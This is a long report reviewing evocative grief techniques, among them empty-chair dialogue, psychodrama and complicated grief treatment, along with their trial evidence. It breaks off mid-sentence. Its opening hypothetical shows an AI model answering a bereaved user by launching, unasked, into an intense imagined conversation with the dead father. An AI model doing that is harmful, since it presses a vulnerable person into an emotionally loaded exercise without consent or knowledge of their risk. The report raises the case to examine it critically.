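# Intense experiential techniques for grief and their use by AI assistants

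## Grief, prolonged grief disorder and techniques that stir strong feeling

Grief is the response of mind, body and behaviour to a death. Most people come through it without professional help. For the minority whose grief stays intense and disabling, therapists have developed exercises that deliberately bring up strong emotion. The bereaved person may speak to the dead as though they were present, act out a scene with them, or retell the death in detail. These exercises are evocative techniques, meant to arouse a feeling in the moment rather than talk about it. AI chat systems can now give instructions for these exercises to anyone who mentions a death.

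Suppose a user writes to an AI assistant at one in the morning, "My dad died and I never apologised to him." The assistant might say it is sorry and ask what happened between them. Or it might answer, "Close your eyes and picture him in the room with you. He's listening. Tell him now what you never got to say."

Both replies address the apology. The listening reply leaves the user free to write as much or as little as they like, or to stop. In the other, the assistant asks the user to imagine the father is present and speak to him. A therapist would recognise this as the start of an empty-chair dialogue, in which a person talks to someone absent as if that person were sitting in a facing chair. The user's message doesn't include the date or cause of death, or whether the user is alone, has been drinking or has thought of suicide.

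The assistant in this case is a general assistant, a multi-purpose AI chat system that nobody built, tested or supervises as a treatment. It differs from online therapy such as the eight-week Swedish grief programme that Berglund, Eklund and colleagues (2026) tested in *Feasibility, acceptability and potential effects of internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy*, where a psychologist interviewed every applicant before treatment and therapists sent written feedback on the exercises. The instruction to picture the father is also unprompted, because the user neither asked for the exercise nor agreed to it. If the assistant had first described the exercise and the user had agreed, the instruction would not be unprompted, though it might still be a bad idea.

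### The usual course of grief

In the first weeks and months, most bereaved people go through what clinicians call acute grief, which involves longing for the dead person, pangs of emotional pain, loss of interest in ordinary life and withdrawal from others. *Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder* (Hilberdink, Ghainder and colleagues, 2023) describes how this usually gives way to integrated grief, which still hurts but no longer fills the day or stops the person from functioning. To reach integrated grief, the person has to acknowledge that the death is real, allow both good and bad feelings about it, and form a new idea of the future without the one who died. As grief declines, reminders still set off waves of it, and the American Psychiatric Association's *Prolonged Grief Disorder* page notes that feelings may rise again at different times without calling for treatment.

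What counts as usual also depends on where the mourner lives. Hilberdink and colleagues report that the accepted mourning period is about one year in Germany and three years for a parent or child in some Chinese traditions, while Balinese rituals can continue for up to ten years after the death. People in Taiwan strongly discourage widows from crying in front of the deceased. Among Cambodian refugees, dreams and hallucinations of the dead are a central part of normal grief, but Western clinicians often take them for a symptom. Some mourning rituals give the bereaved an occasion to apologise to the dead, which the user in the opening case never managed to do.

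### When grief becomes a disorder

Prolonged grief disorder (PGD) is the diagnosis for grief that does not make this transition. It entered the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) in 2018 and the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual (DSM-5-TR) in 2022. Most older studies call roughly the same condition "complicated grief".

*The prevalence of prolonged grief disorder* (Nafarieh, Krüger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the ICD-11 criteria in full. The person must have persistent longing for the dead person or persistent preoccupation with them, along with intense emotional pain such as sadness, guilt, anger, numbness or difficulty accepting the death. The grief must seriously impair family life, work or another important area, or the person must be able to keep functioning only through great extra effort. It must also have lasted at least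 six months, and clearly longer than is expected in the person's culture or religion.

DSM-5-TR sets the minimum at twelve months for adults and six for children and adolescents. The longing or preoccupation must have been present nearly every day for the past month, along with at least three of eight symptoms:

- a sense of having lost part of oneself
- strong disbelief that the death has happened
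- staying away from whatever brings the death to mind
- severe emotional pain, for instance sorrow or anger
- difficulty returning to friends, interests and plans
- emotional numbness
- a sense that life is meaningless
- intense loneliness

The user's guilt about the apology would fit under emotional pain in ICD-11's description of prolonged grief disorder. On its own, it is very weak evidence of the disorder, since someone could have written the same sentence a few days or nine years after their father's death.

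### How common it is

Two prevalence figures for prolonged grief disorder recur in the literature, each for a different kind of death. Lundorff, Holmgren and colleagues (2017), in *Prevalence of prolonged grief disorder in adult bereavement*, pooled 14 studies with 8,035 participants and estimated a prevalence of 9.8% among bereaved adults, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.8 to 14.0%. The deaths were mostly non-violent, and the participants were not psychiatric patients. For deaths by accident, disaster, suicide or homicide, Djelantik and colleagues (2020), in *The prevalence of prolonged grief disorder in bereaved individuals following unnatural losses*, pooled 25 studies with 4,774 adults and estimated 49%, with a very wide interval of 33.6 to 65.4%. Rates were higher after a violent killing or the death of an only child, and lower when more time had passed.

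Both figures are probably too high. Only half of the studies in the 2017 analysis used probability samples drawn from registers, and people hit hard by a death are more likely to volunteer for research on grief. *Cross-national analysis of the prevalence of prolonged grief disorder* (Comtesse, Smid and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 studies and found average rates of 5% in probability samples and 16% in the others. In *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence* (2026), the psychologist Maarten Eisma puts the rate in representative samples of bereaved adults at 3 to 4%. Eisma was replying to *Global prevalence of prolonged grief disorder during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which estimated a rate of 24% for people bereaved during the pandemic. At least 10 of its 13 studies relied on convenience samples. Measurement also raises the estimates,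 because most studies count everyone who passes a cut-off on a questionnaire, and no clinician checks the result.

After an ordinary death, then, one in twenty is a better guess at the rate of PGD than one in ten. After a violent death the risk is several times higher, though the estimate of half relies on samples of the kind that Eisma criticises. Neither figure applies directly to people who talk to a chatbot about a death, because they are also self-selected. PGD may well be more common among them than among bereaved people in general, and I know of no reason to think it is rarer.

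### Why a trial needs a control group

Prolonged grief disorder (PGD) becomes less common as time passes. One study reviewed by Nafarieh and colleagues followed bereaved caregivers and found PGD in 7.3% of them at six months and 1.9% at three years. A researcher who had given those caregivers an ineffective treatment at six months might have credited it with this drop of about three quarters.

Fourteen people enrolled in the Swedish programme, and ten answered the final questionnaires. Symptoms of prolonged grief, post-traumatic stress and depression fell. Without a comparison group, Berglund and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from the programme and how much from the passage of eight weeks, and they call for a randomised trial. People who dropped out received no final questionnaire, so the results may leave out those whom the exercises suited least.

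A controlled trial assigns people at random to the treatment or to something else and compares the groups afterwards. Researchers usually express the difference as an effect size, d:

d = (average score of the control group − average score of the treated group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. In an invented trial, both groups start at 80 points on a grief questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 16. The treated group ends at 60 and the control group at 68, so d is 8 ÷ 16, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that about 69% of treated people end up better off than the average person in the control group, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect. Without a control group, the treatment would seem to have lowered scores by 20 points, although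 12 of those points would have come off anyway.

What a trial can show depends largely on what its control group receives. Comparison with a waiting list shows whether a treatment works better than the passage of time. Supportive care (listening, explanation, encouragement and monitoring, without evocative techniques) is a harder test because it also accounts for the benefit of regular attention. In *Emotion-focused therapy in the treatment of prolonged grief disorder*, Gamoneda, Caperos and colleagues (2026) plan a trial with 128 participants. Half will see a therapist who uses dialogues designed to activate emotional pain, and half will work through self-help exercises drawn from the same therapy. A difference between the groups would be stronger evidence about the therapist's contribution than about the effect of the dialogues.

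Hardly any of these studies tests a single exercise on its own. Hilberdink and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies of grief therapies with a large ritual or symbolic part, such as farewell ceremonies or dialogue with the deceased. Patients improved, but the benefit came mostly from the treatment as a whole and did not depend on particular ritual elements. A good result for a full course of therapy is therefore weak evidence for one of its exercises used on its own.

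### Continuing bonds and time off from grief

Many bereaved people keep up an inner relationship with the person who died, which researchers call a continuing bond. Talking to a dead parent, for example, is not in itself a sign that something is wrong. Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy*, distinguish bonds based on objects, such as photographs, clothes or a grave, from bonds based on experiences, such as a felt presence or an imagined conversation. Continuing bonds can give people a chance to say goodbye or settle unfinished business, but many people hide them for fear that family and friends will think they are unwell.

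The dual-process model, which Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut put forward in 1999, addresses how much of this a person can take at one time. According to their summary in *Overload* (Stroebe and Schut, 2016), bereavement brings two sorts of strain. Some of it comes from the loss itself, and people cope with it by remembering, weeping or visiting the grave. The rest comes from what the death has changed, such as a lost income, a move to a cheaper home or having to bring up children alone. People move back and forth between facing the loss and rebuilding their lives, and they also need time off from both. The original paper, *The dual process model of coping with bereavement*, describes a need for "dosage" of grieving.

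On this account, grief can go wrong in opposite directions. People with chronic grief stay fixed on the person who died, while those with absent or delayed grief throw themselves into work and avoid facing the death. Stroebe and Schut later added overload, the feeling of having more to deal with than one can manage. The model describes much that mourners report, but its central mechanism, the back-and-forth movement, has rarely been tested directly. *Application of the dual process model in end-of-life and bereavement interventions*, a scoping review from October 2026, found that only 7 of 17 studies measured any of the processes the model proposes, and that researchers mostly inferred the movement rather than measuring it.

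Many evocative techniques rest on the narrower idea that avoidance prolongs grief. A woman who cannot bear to think of her husband's death stays away from the hospital, puts his photographs in a drawer and changes the subject when his name comes up. Avoiding these reminders brings relief, so she keeps doing it. She never finds out that the pain would rise and then ease, and the death never becomes an ordinary fact of her life. Treatment helps her face what she avoids, in steps. The Swedish participants planned a visit to a place such as the grave, then wrote about the moment of death, then looked at pictures and wrote to the person they had lost.

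The two ideas conflict slightly. Avoidance is a symptom in DSM-5-TR and a target of treatment, but in the dual-process model some avoidance is part of healthy coping. The user who never apologised may have avoided thinking about the quarrel for years and might benefit from facing it. Or they may have gone over it every night since the funeral and could need sleep instead.

### Four levels of intensity

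Grief exercises differ in how directly they make the dead person, or the death, feel present. The order below is a working one for this report and does not come from a clinical scale.

| Level | What the person does | In the opening case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Talks about the dead person | The user describes the father and the quarrel |
| 2 | Writes an unsent letter | The user writes the apology down |
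| 3 | Addresses the dead person in the present tense | The user pictures the father in the room and apologises aloud |
| 4 | Hears or voices the dead person's answers, or relives the death | The user replies as the father, or goes back to the moment the hospital rang |

Someone writing a letter to the dead person sets the pace, can stop mid-sentence and can reread it the next day. Speaking to the dead person in the present tense removes some of that distance. At the fourth level, the person also has to face either an answer, which may or may not be forgiving, or the worst moment of the loss. This level includes the empty-chair dialogue once the person changes seats, much of psychodrama (a therapy in which people act out scenes from life, usually in a group), and imaginal revisiting, in which the person retells how they learned of the death as if it were happening now. A griefbot, a chatbot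 made to talk like a particular dead person, also reaches this level because it supplies the answers.

The order of the levels is approximate. A plain question about the father may bring on more tears than a letter would, and in the Swedish programme participants wrote an account of the death a week before their first letter. That letter came in the fourth of eight weekly modules, after participants had been given an explanation of grief and a reason for each kind of exercise, and had practised facing smaller reminders. The reply that tells the user to picture the father goes straight to level three in its first sentence.

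## Conversations with the dead person: the empty chair and psychodrama

The instruction to picture the father in the room comes from psychodrama. Early in the twentieth century its founder, the psychiatrist Jacob Moreno, had people act out their troubles instead of describing them. He believed that moving around a physical space would help them express feelings and explore their relationships. Therapists of several schools later simplified his method to use just a pair of chairs. *Experiential therapies including Chairwork* (Ottingerová, Halamová and Szitás, 2026) calls the whole family of methods chairwork and traces it from psychodrama to Gestalt therapy, emotion-focused therapy and some forms of cognitive therapy.

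Gestalt therapy, which Fritz Perls and others developed in the middle of the twentieth century, focuses on what a person feels and does in the present. Perls did not use supporting actors as Moreno had, so the client played every part and changed seats as the conversation required. Leslie Greenberg and colleagues later used the chairs in emotion-focused therapy, which they first called process-experiential therapy. They made the exercise part of a warm, accepting relationship with the therapist and specified when to use it.

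Emotion-focused therapists use chairs in two main ways. In two-chair dialogue, a person argues with themselves, usually as an inner critic in one chair and the target of the criticism in the other. In empty-chair dialogue, the second chair represents someone else, such as a living parent, a former partner or a person who has died.

In the theory behind the exercise, strong feeling is not enough, and it matters which emotion the person reaches. Gamoneda and colleagues describe a progression that starts with secondary emotions, which cover other emotions, as irritability may cover shame. Beneath them is a "maladaptive primary" emotion, typically loneliness, shame or fear, which is an immediate reaction that belongs more to an old hurt than to the present situation. The therapist helps the person feel this pain and say what they needed at the time. That makes room for an "adaptive primary" emotion,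 one that fits the situation, such as sorrow over a loss or anger at mistreatment. In grief, therapists particularly want the person to feel the sadness of the death and some sense of connection with the one who died.

### An empty-chair dialogue, step by step

Much of what follows comes from *Meaning-Focused Grief Therapy*, SevenPonds' interview with Robert Neimeyer, an American psychologist who has used dialogues with the dead for fifty years. His procedure largely overlaps with that of emotion-focused therapy, though he is not strictly an emotion-focused therapist.

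Before starting chair work, an emotion-focused therapist listens for a marker, a sign that a particular exercise might suit. *Qualitative Analysis of Chair Tasks in Emotion-Focused Therapy Video Sessions* gives the marker for empty-chair work as an unresolved, troubling emotional experience with someone important, which therapists call unfinished business. The marker for two-chair work is a critical inner voice. In the opening case, "I never apologised to him" is unfinished business with a father. But if the next sentence were "I'm a disgusting person", a therapist might work on the self-criticism first.

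At this stage, Neimeyer looks for both a need for the conversation and a readiness to have it. A client who wishes they could hear the dead person's voice, or regrets a rift that the two never repaired, seems to have both. The dialogue is better suited to people who are struggling with their relationship with the dead person. People who are stuck on the death itself, especially after a suicide or homicide, first have to find a way to tell that story without it overwhelming them again.

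Next the therapist helps the client picture the dead person. Neimeyer often asks the client to imagine that the person might accept an invitation to join the session, from a place beyond any pain they had in life. In the interview's worked example, a man has invited his father for a talk that the two never had. The man closes his eyes, and Neimeyer asks what the father is wearing. The man thinks it is a golf shirt, probably the blue one. As Neimeyer asks more questions, the man describes jeans, battered tennis shoes, a slouch that his mother used to nag about, and laughter in his father's eyes. Neimeyer asks how it feels to see that laughter. The man tears up a little and says it feels really good. Neimeyer waits until then to ask how he would like to tell his father so.

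The questions about clothes build the scene gradually, and the client supplies every detail. The answers can also give the therapist a reason to slow down before anyone says anything painful, for example if the client sees the father scowling or sees nothing at all.

Once the conversation starts, the therapist keeps the client talking to the dead person rather than about them, so "He never listened" becomes "Dad, you never listened." If the client mentions regret in general terms, Neimeyer asks them to tell the dead person exactly what they regret. Blame and sorrow often come out mixed together, and many mourners find the blame harder to express because they feel they have no right to be angry with someone who has died. Emotion-focused therapists try to help clients express both, because they believe people who hold back their anger or sadness stay stuck in a vague mixture of hurt and complaint.

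The therapist then turns to the unmet need. Someone who has just said "You were never there" might go on to say "I needed you to come to see me in hospital." Ottingerová and colleagues describe the aim as helping the client feel entitled to what they needed and assert it to the imagined other. Unlike a living parent, who might still meet the need, the dead person no longer can, which may be one reason why the dialogue so often turns from anger to grief at this point.

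When the client runs out of words and glances at the therapist as if to ask what happens next, Neimeyer has them move to the dead person's chair and answer as that person. Neimeyer prefers a physical move because giving each voice its own place helps the client tell them apart. Online clients close their eyes instead, and Neimeyer invites the dead person, for example a father who "has been listening", to reply. Some people who write the conversation on paper use a different colour of ink for each voice.

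One of Neimeyer's clients had lost a daughter to suicide and could not stop asking why she hadn't called that night. When the mother sat in the daughter's chair, she slouched like a teenager, pointed a finger and said, "Mom this is so not about you." Still speaking as her daughter, she said she had been the moon to her mother's earth as a small child, but that other relationships mattered too by the time she was a young woman. Neimeyer asked the "daughter" to say more that would help her mother understand. Afterwards the mother reported that she could ask her daughter questions in the shower or the kitchen and get an answer.

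That is an example of a changed view of the other person, which emotion-focused therapists regard as the turning point. Some people come to understand the other person better and forgive them, while others stop excusing what the person did and hold them responsible. Ottingerová and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Greenberg and Wanda Malcolm in which clients who expressed intense emotion, asserted their needs and came to see the other person differently had better outcomes than clients who did not complete these steps. The finding fits the theory, but it is a correlation, and people who were already recovering may have found the steps easier.

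The mother had no new evidence about why her daughter died. She made up the answer from what she knew of the girl, and it may have been wrong. Neimeyer replies that the mourner keeps the conflict going in memory and imagination, so it has to be settled there. This argument is plausible when the trouble is guilt or resentment, but weaker when the mourner needs to know a fact, such as whether the dead person suffered, because imagining an answer cannot establish whether it is true.

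At the end, the client returns to their own seat and talks over what happened with the therapist. Gamino (2025), in *Using the Empty Chair Technique with Bereaved Parents*, teaches clinicians the procedure as warm-up, action and reflection, and classes the training session as advanced. Neimeyer seldom ends with a final goodbye. Clients more often say "see you later", and some need several sessions. Clients may also continue the conversation in a journal at home and bring it to the next appointment.

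### Maria

Neimeyer published a short case in 2012 that shows how little a therapist may need to say. Hatherley and colleagues quote the exchange. Maria, aged 45, was grieving for a pregnancy she had terminated. Neimeyer suggested that she tell her daughter about the life she had wished for her. Maria described "two loving parents" who weren't frightened of their own child. She said she had been afraid that she would not be what the child needed, but that she had still loved her.

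Neimeyer offered Maria one of her own lines in a different tense, "I do love you," and she repeated it with feeling. Then she hesitated and added that her love should have been enough, "but I had my own needs." Neimeyer encouraged her to name them, and she told her daughter that she had needed support and more commitment in the marriage.

These few sentences contain most of the steps. Maria moves from regret to fear, then to love, and then to an unmet need. The need concerns her marriage, although she is talking to her daughter. A therapist following a script that called for an apology to the daughter could easily have missed it. The change from "loved" to "do love" also matters, because it moved Maria from reporting a past feeling to feeling it during the session.

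The quoted exchange contains no reply from the daughter, who didn't live long enough to have a voice Maria could remember. Field and Horowitz also used a one-sided empty-chair dialogue, but to measure unresolved grief rather than treat it. They asked people whose husband or wife had died about six months earlier to speak to the spouse as if it were their last chance, then had them complete a questionnaire about anger, guilt, helplessness and difficulty accepting the death.

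### Trials of the empty chair

*Resolving "Unfinished Business"* (Paivio and Greenberg, 1995), the best-known trial, recruited 34 adults because they had unresolved feelings about someone important to them, not because they were bereaved. It randomly assigned half to individual therapy built around empty-chair dialogue and half to a group that taught them about unfinished business. The therapy clients improved significantly more, and most of them made gains large enough to matter in their lives. They had largely kept these gains a year later.

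The comparison was uneven, though. According to Ottingerová and colleagues' review, the therapy clients had twelve weekly sessions of 50 minutes, or ten hours alone with a therapist, while the others had three two-hour group meetings. Paivio and Greenberg also took the later measurements after the therapy but not after the classes, so nobody knows how the education group was doing at one year. The trial is fair evidence that a course of empty-chair therapy does more than a few classes, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the empty-chair technique and how much from ten hours with an attentive professional.

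Greenberg, Warwar and Malcolm ran a similar trial in 2008 with 46 people who carried emotional injuries, such as betrayal or abandonment by a parent or partner. Half had twelve weeks of therapy with the empty chair and half attended an education group. Ottingerová and colleagues report that the therapy clients forgave more, let go of more and had fewer symptoms than the education group, and that they still had fewer symptoms three months later. Some people let go of the injury without forgiving whoever had caused it, which suggests that a mourner who can't forgive a dead parent hasn't necessarily failed at the exercise.

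The most important trial for bereavement comes from Bosnia and Herzegovina. *Dialogical Exposure with Traumatically Bereaved Bosnian Women* (Hagl, Powell and colleagues, 2014) reports on 119 women whose husbands had died in the war or were still missing. All of them attended seven group sessions. In some groups, the women spoke to their husbands, imagined in an empty chair. In the others, they talked about their husbands and supported one another. The researchers assigned the women "quasi-randomly", meaning not entirely by chance, so the groups may have differed from the start.

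Comparing the empty chair with supportive groups is a much harder test than comparing it with an education class. Women in both kinds of group improved between the first measurement and the last session, by an average of d = 0.56 with the empty chair and d = 0.34 with support alone. At the end of treatment, the empty-chair groups had less traumatic grief (d = 0.37) and less avoidance of reminders (d = 0.73) than the supportive groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 64% of the women who used the chair had less traumatic grief than the average woman in a supportive group, and about 77% had less avoidance. Gains lasted for at least a year.

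Hagl and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the treatment "showed little additional effects" over supportive groups. This is compatible with a d of 0.73 because the advantage was confined to particular outcomes, and the supportive groups also made significant gains in general mental health. The theory would predict the largest difference in avoidance, since a woman who speaks to her dead husband in the chair is doing what she has avoided. Ottingerová and colleagues call the enactment "necessary" for breaking through avoidance. The trial doesn't show this, because although the chair reduced avoidance more than mutual support did, the trial didn't compare it with other ways of facing reminders, such as visiting the grave or looking at photographs.

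The group format makes the result harder to interpret. Only one woman at a time held the dialogue while the others watched, so each must have spent far more time watching other people's conversations than having her own. Watching may have helped, or a short turn in the chair may have been enough. The women may also have had too little time in the chair for the trial to show the exercise's full effect.

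*Emotion-Focused Therapy's Empty-Chair Task for Complicated Grief* (Gamoneda Larripa, Jódar Anchía and Timul'ák, 2025) comes closest to testing a single empty-chair session for complicated grief. Its 26 participants had three individual sessions by video or a similar remote link and used the empty chair in the second. Symptoms fell from before treatment to after it, with large effect sizes, and were lower still two months later, when 36% of participants had made a clinically significant change. Participants who got further towards resolving their unfinished business in the empty-chair session improved more.

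This open trial had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened without the therapy. The link between resolution and recovery has the same weakness as in Greenberg and Malcolm's study, because people with milder grief may have found resolution easier. Nearly two thirds of participants (64%) did not reach the threshold. The results are still encouraging for a first trial, and they indicate that the exercise can work when therapist and client are not in the same room. By September 2026, no randomised trial had tested emotion-focused therapy for PGD, as Gamoneda and colleagues note in the protocol for their planned trial.

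Hatherley and colleagues state that the empty chair eases symptoms of complicated grief, but the three studies they cite give weaker support than this statement implies. Only the open trial just described comes close to testing the exercise itself, and it had no control group. The other two studies tested whole programmes. One is a 2005 trial of complicated grief treatment, a 16-session programme in which an imagined conversation is one of several parts. The other is a randomised trial by Bardideh and colleagues (2025) of an integrated group therapy for people bereaved by COVID-19.

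*Islamically Integrated Chair-Work for Bereaved Muslims*, a further study registered by Ibn Haldun University, may show whether the method suits people from other traditions. Its participants are Muslims with prolonged grief and unfinished business. The first phase is empathic attunement with the therapist, and a later phase adds spiritual and practical activities to the chair work. Such an adaptation seems sensible because Neimeyer advises against the exercise for people whose religion rules out a purely symbolic conversation with the dead.

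### The wider evidence on chairwork

Ottingerová and colleagues searched two databases for chairwork trials published up to August 2024 and included 22 that they classed as randomised. The trials covered problems ranging from depression, childhood abuse and social anxiety to indecision about a career. Only the Bosnian trial was about bereavement. In 17 trials, chairwork was one part of a longer therapy, and the reviewers could not separate its effect from that of the rest of the therapy. The other five tested chairwork on its own.

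The trials are of poor quality. The reviewers rated two at low risk of bias, 14 at high risk, and eight as raising some concerns. These ratings add up to 24, but the review lists only 22 trials, so either one of the counts is wrong or the ratings include reports outside the final list. Even if both extra ratings were in the high-risk group, 12 of the 22 trials would still be at high risk. The most common faults were missing outcome data and the lack of a protocol registered in advance. All the trials relied on participants' own reports, and people who have just had an intense experience with a therapist they like may rate themselves generously.

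The number of independent trials is probably also below 22. Three of the reports compare the same two versions of a therapy for adults abused in childhood, and at least one analyses part of a larger comparison.

Ottingerová and colleagues call the support for chairwork "robust" and give effect sizes from 0.20 to 1.73. The highest comes from a trial of process-experiential therapy for depression and measures change from before treatment to after it. In the same trial, cognitive behavioural therapy, the standard alternative, had an effect size of 1.69. The two treatments worked about equally well against depression, so the 1.73 on its own might make chairwork seem more powerful than it is.

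Elsewhere in the review, chairwork also tends to do better than education groups and about as well as other active treatments. Two small trials on lingering anger found no significant difference between chair methods and cognitive therapy. In one trial for depression, 79% of clients recovered with emotion-focused therapy and 68% with the supportive relationship alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. There were exceptions, including a depression study in which clients who did chairwork had fewer relapses over 18 months.

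The comparison most relevant to grieving people comes from a 2010 trial in which Sandra Paivio and colleagues gave 45 adult survivors of childhood abuse the same therapy in two versions. One group confronted the abuser in an empty chair. The other explored the same memories with an empathic therapist and pictured the abuser only in their minds. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them, although more people dropped out of the chair version. If that result carries over to grief, talking gently and closely with a client about their dead father may help as much as having the client speak to him in an empty chair. This is only one small trial, and it did not study bereavement, but few studies in this literature isolate the effect of the chair so well.

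Stronger feeling does not reliably bring a better result either. One trial compared two-chair dialogue with a structured reasoning exercise for 50 people who could not decide whether to stay with their partner. Two-chair dialogue stirred up more emotion (d = 0.72), but both exercises reduced indecision by a similar amount. People who had been undecided for more than a year did better with the reasoning exercise. In one of the childhood-abuse studies, however, clients who engaged more fully with the empty chair went on to resolve more. Perhaps feeling has to be strong enough for something to change, and more of it adds little beyond that point, but the trials are too small to settle this.

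### Letters, graves and farewell ceremonies

Clients in therapy can also address the dead without using a chair. *Ritual in Therapy for Prolonged Grief* (Wojtkowiak, Lind and Smid, 2021), the review that Hilberdink and colleagues drew on, starts from six established treatments that include a ceremony or some symbolic exchange with the dead person.

| Treatment | What the mourner does |
| --- | --- |
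| Complicated grief treatment | Holds an imagined conversation with the dead person |
| Integrated cognitive behavioural therapy for grief | Walks to the grave to tell and ask what was left unsaid, and dedicates a memento |
| Writing therapy for grief | Writes to an imagined person who matters to them |
| Finding Meaning in Loss | Writes a "hello again" letter, then a letter back from the dead person, and holds a ritual of remembrance or renewal |
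| Brief eclectic psychotherapy for traumatic grief | Keeps a continuing farewell letter, holds an imagined conversation and ends with a farewell ritual |
| Narrative exposure therapy | Lights a candle at the start of treatment and holds a ritual at the end |

Some of these therapies work towards a farewell and others towards a reunion of sorts, with the "hello again" letter close to Neimeyer's "see you later". All six are structured, however. Wojtkowiak and colleagues argue that ritual lets people feel painful emotions safely because it has a clear beginning and end, and because participants know that the act is symbolic even while it feels real. They also suggest that ritual might suit grief in particular, because a person with severe grief may refuse to accept the death while knowing that it has happened, and a symbolic act lets them act on both attitudes.

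Their review does not test this idea. The 22 studies, selected from 4,410 records, covered people as different as widowed older adults, parents after a perinatal death and survivors of genocide. Most of the studies measured only the treatment as a whole, so we cannot tell how much a letter or a ceremony contributed. This literature gives no reason to think that an empty chair, the more intense exercise, works better than a letter.

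### How psychodrama works

Psychodrama includes the other participants whom Gestalt therapy removed. A session normally takes place in a group, under a trained leader called the director. It has three phases.

In the warm-up, the group talks, moves about or does short exercises until people feel able to take part. One member then comes forward with something to work on and becomes the protagonist. If this were the person who never apologised to their father, the director would ask when the quarrel happened and who else was there, then help them lay out the room with whatever furniture is available.

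In the action phase, the protagonist acts out the scene. They pick another member of the group to play the father. This person, called an auxiliary, has never met him, so the director uses role reversal to show the auxiliary how he behaved. The protagonist takes the father's place, talks as he talked, perhaps folds their arms as he did, and then returns to their own position while the auxiliary repeats the performance. Later, the director may reverse the roles again so that the protagonist can feel what it was like to be the father in that kitchen. Changing seats in an empty-chair dialogue is also role reversal, but without an auxiliary.

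In doubling, the director or a group member stands beside or just behind the protagonist and says in the first person what the protagonist may be thinking but has not said, such as "I was frightened you'd laugh at me." The protagonist repeats the line in their own words if it is right, or corrects it if it is wrong. Neimeyer did something very similar when he offered Maria the words "I do love you."

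A psychodrama can also include scenes that never happened. After replaying the quarrel, the group can stage the apology that never took place, at the hospital bedside or years later, with the auxiliary playing the father who hears it. Staging such a scene is usually why someone in grief does the exercise.

In the sharing phase, the actors step out of their roles and the group sits down together. Members say what the scene brought up from their own lives. By convention they don't analyse the protagonist or give advice, so that someone who has just revealed a lot isn't left alone or judged. Gamino's empty-chair stages of warm-up, action and reflection follow the same pattern, with the therapist taking the group's place at the end.

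### The evidence on psychodrama

Researchers have tested psychodrama on many problems, usually in small trials. The *Integrative systematic review of psychodrama psychotherapy research* includes a Turkish study of 28 women with major depression. Depression fell about as much in those who had sixteen weekly three-hour psychodrama sessions along with medication as in those who took medication alone. But in another Turkish trial, with 113 smokers, adding psychodrama to their treatment helped more of them stop in the early period. Among 77 Finnish public employees with burnout, those in psychodrama gained more in "sense of coherence", roughly the feeling that life is understandable and manageable, than those in an analytic group.

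*Psychodrama Group Therapy for Social Issues* covers controlled trials for problems including opioid dependence, oppositional behaviour, Parkinson's disease and poor control of aggression. It also includes work on traumatic experiences, which is closer to the situation of someone bereaved by violence. Nine of the trauma studies in *Investigating the role of drama-based strategies in addressing psychological trauma* used psychodrama, mostly in face-to-face groups, but they varied in how closely they followed the classical method, and some combined it with mindfulness, yoga or medication.

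There is very little evidence on psychodrama for grief. There seems to be no controlled trial of it as a treatment for PGD and no meta-analysis of its effects on grief, though a small study could exist in such a scattered literature. Results for smoking or burnout provide almost no evidence about whether a widow benefits from watching a stranger play her husband.

The Bosnian trial gives psychodrama a little support, because women in it also spoke to the dead in front of a group. That support is limited, since nobody in those groups played the husbands. The case for psychodrama in grief therefore rests on its similarity to the empty chair, on clinical experience and on the reasonable idea that rehearsing an unfinished conversation could help. That may be enough for an experienced director to use it with a willing group, but it is no basis for telling a grieving person that the method works.

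### Who speaks for the dead person

In an empty-chair dialogue, the mourner supplies every word the dead person says. Hatherley and colleagues describe the exercise as essentially structured self-reflection, since the answers come from the client's own memories and assumptions. One of the principles Gamino lists for it is "self-multiplicity", the idea that a person contains several voices, some of them taken from other people. On that view, the mother who answered as her daughter was drawing on a version of the girl she already carried in her mind. The therapist could question that "daughter" and ask her to say more, but did not decide what she said.

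The exercise therefore can't produce a secret that the mourner has never suspected, or a turn of phrase that the dead person would never have used. It can still hurt. Someone who believes their father died angry is quite likely to voice an angry father, and the reply may be more painful because it sounds exactly like him. Whether or not the father was really angry, the therapist has learned what the mourner fears and can work with it.

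In psychodrama, another person, called an auxiliary, may answer as the dead person. The auxiliary starts from what the mourner has shown them but has to improvise in any scene longer than a minute or two, and their own history and temperament shape what they say. This can help a mourner who can only imagine rejection, because they may hear "I knew you were sorry" for the first time, and from another person. But the auxiliary may also say something false or hurtful in the dead person's name, or offer forgiveness that the dead person would have refused.

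Psychodrama has ways to deal with this. The protagonist can stop the scene, say "He'd never have put it like that," then reverse roles and give the answer themselves. The director can interrupt or replace the auxiliary. After the scene, the man who played the father rejoins the group as himself and talks about his own father.

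## Complicated grief treatment and what its trials show

Complicated grief treatment (CGT) also includes a conversation with the dead person, but only after ten sessions of other work. The American psychiatrist Katherine Shear and colleagues began developing the therapy in Pittsburgh in the late 1990s, and they now call it prolonged grief disorder therapy. Its central exercise, retelling the death in detail, comes from a treatment for post-traumatic stress. *Traumatic Grief Treatment* (Harkness, Shear and colleagues, 2002) described four of the first patients. Three randomised trials followed, with 641 participants in total.

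### The sixteen sessions

The first three sessions prepare the client. The therapist asks about the relationship, the death and life since then, and explains prolonged grief and the treatment. The client starts a diary, rating how intense the grief is each day. High ratings help identify what sets the grief off, and low ones may point to activities that bring some relief. The therapist also asks what the client would want from life if the grief were less intense, and together they choose a goal to work towards throughout the treatment.

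The client brings a relative or friend to session 3, who describes how the client has been since the death, hears what the treatment involves and discusses how to help. In a scenario from the Center for Prolonged Grief's *Practice-Focused Training in Prolonged Grief Disorder Therapy* (2022), the client's sister attends and asks whether the treatment is cruel. She has seen the client in agony over reminders of a daughter's death and never wants to see that again. The hardest exercise begins a week later, so there is still time to discuss her concern.

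Sessions 4 to 9 contain most of the evocative work. Shear (2015), in *Complicated Grief Treatment*, introduces one new exercise at a time:

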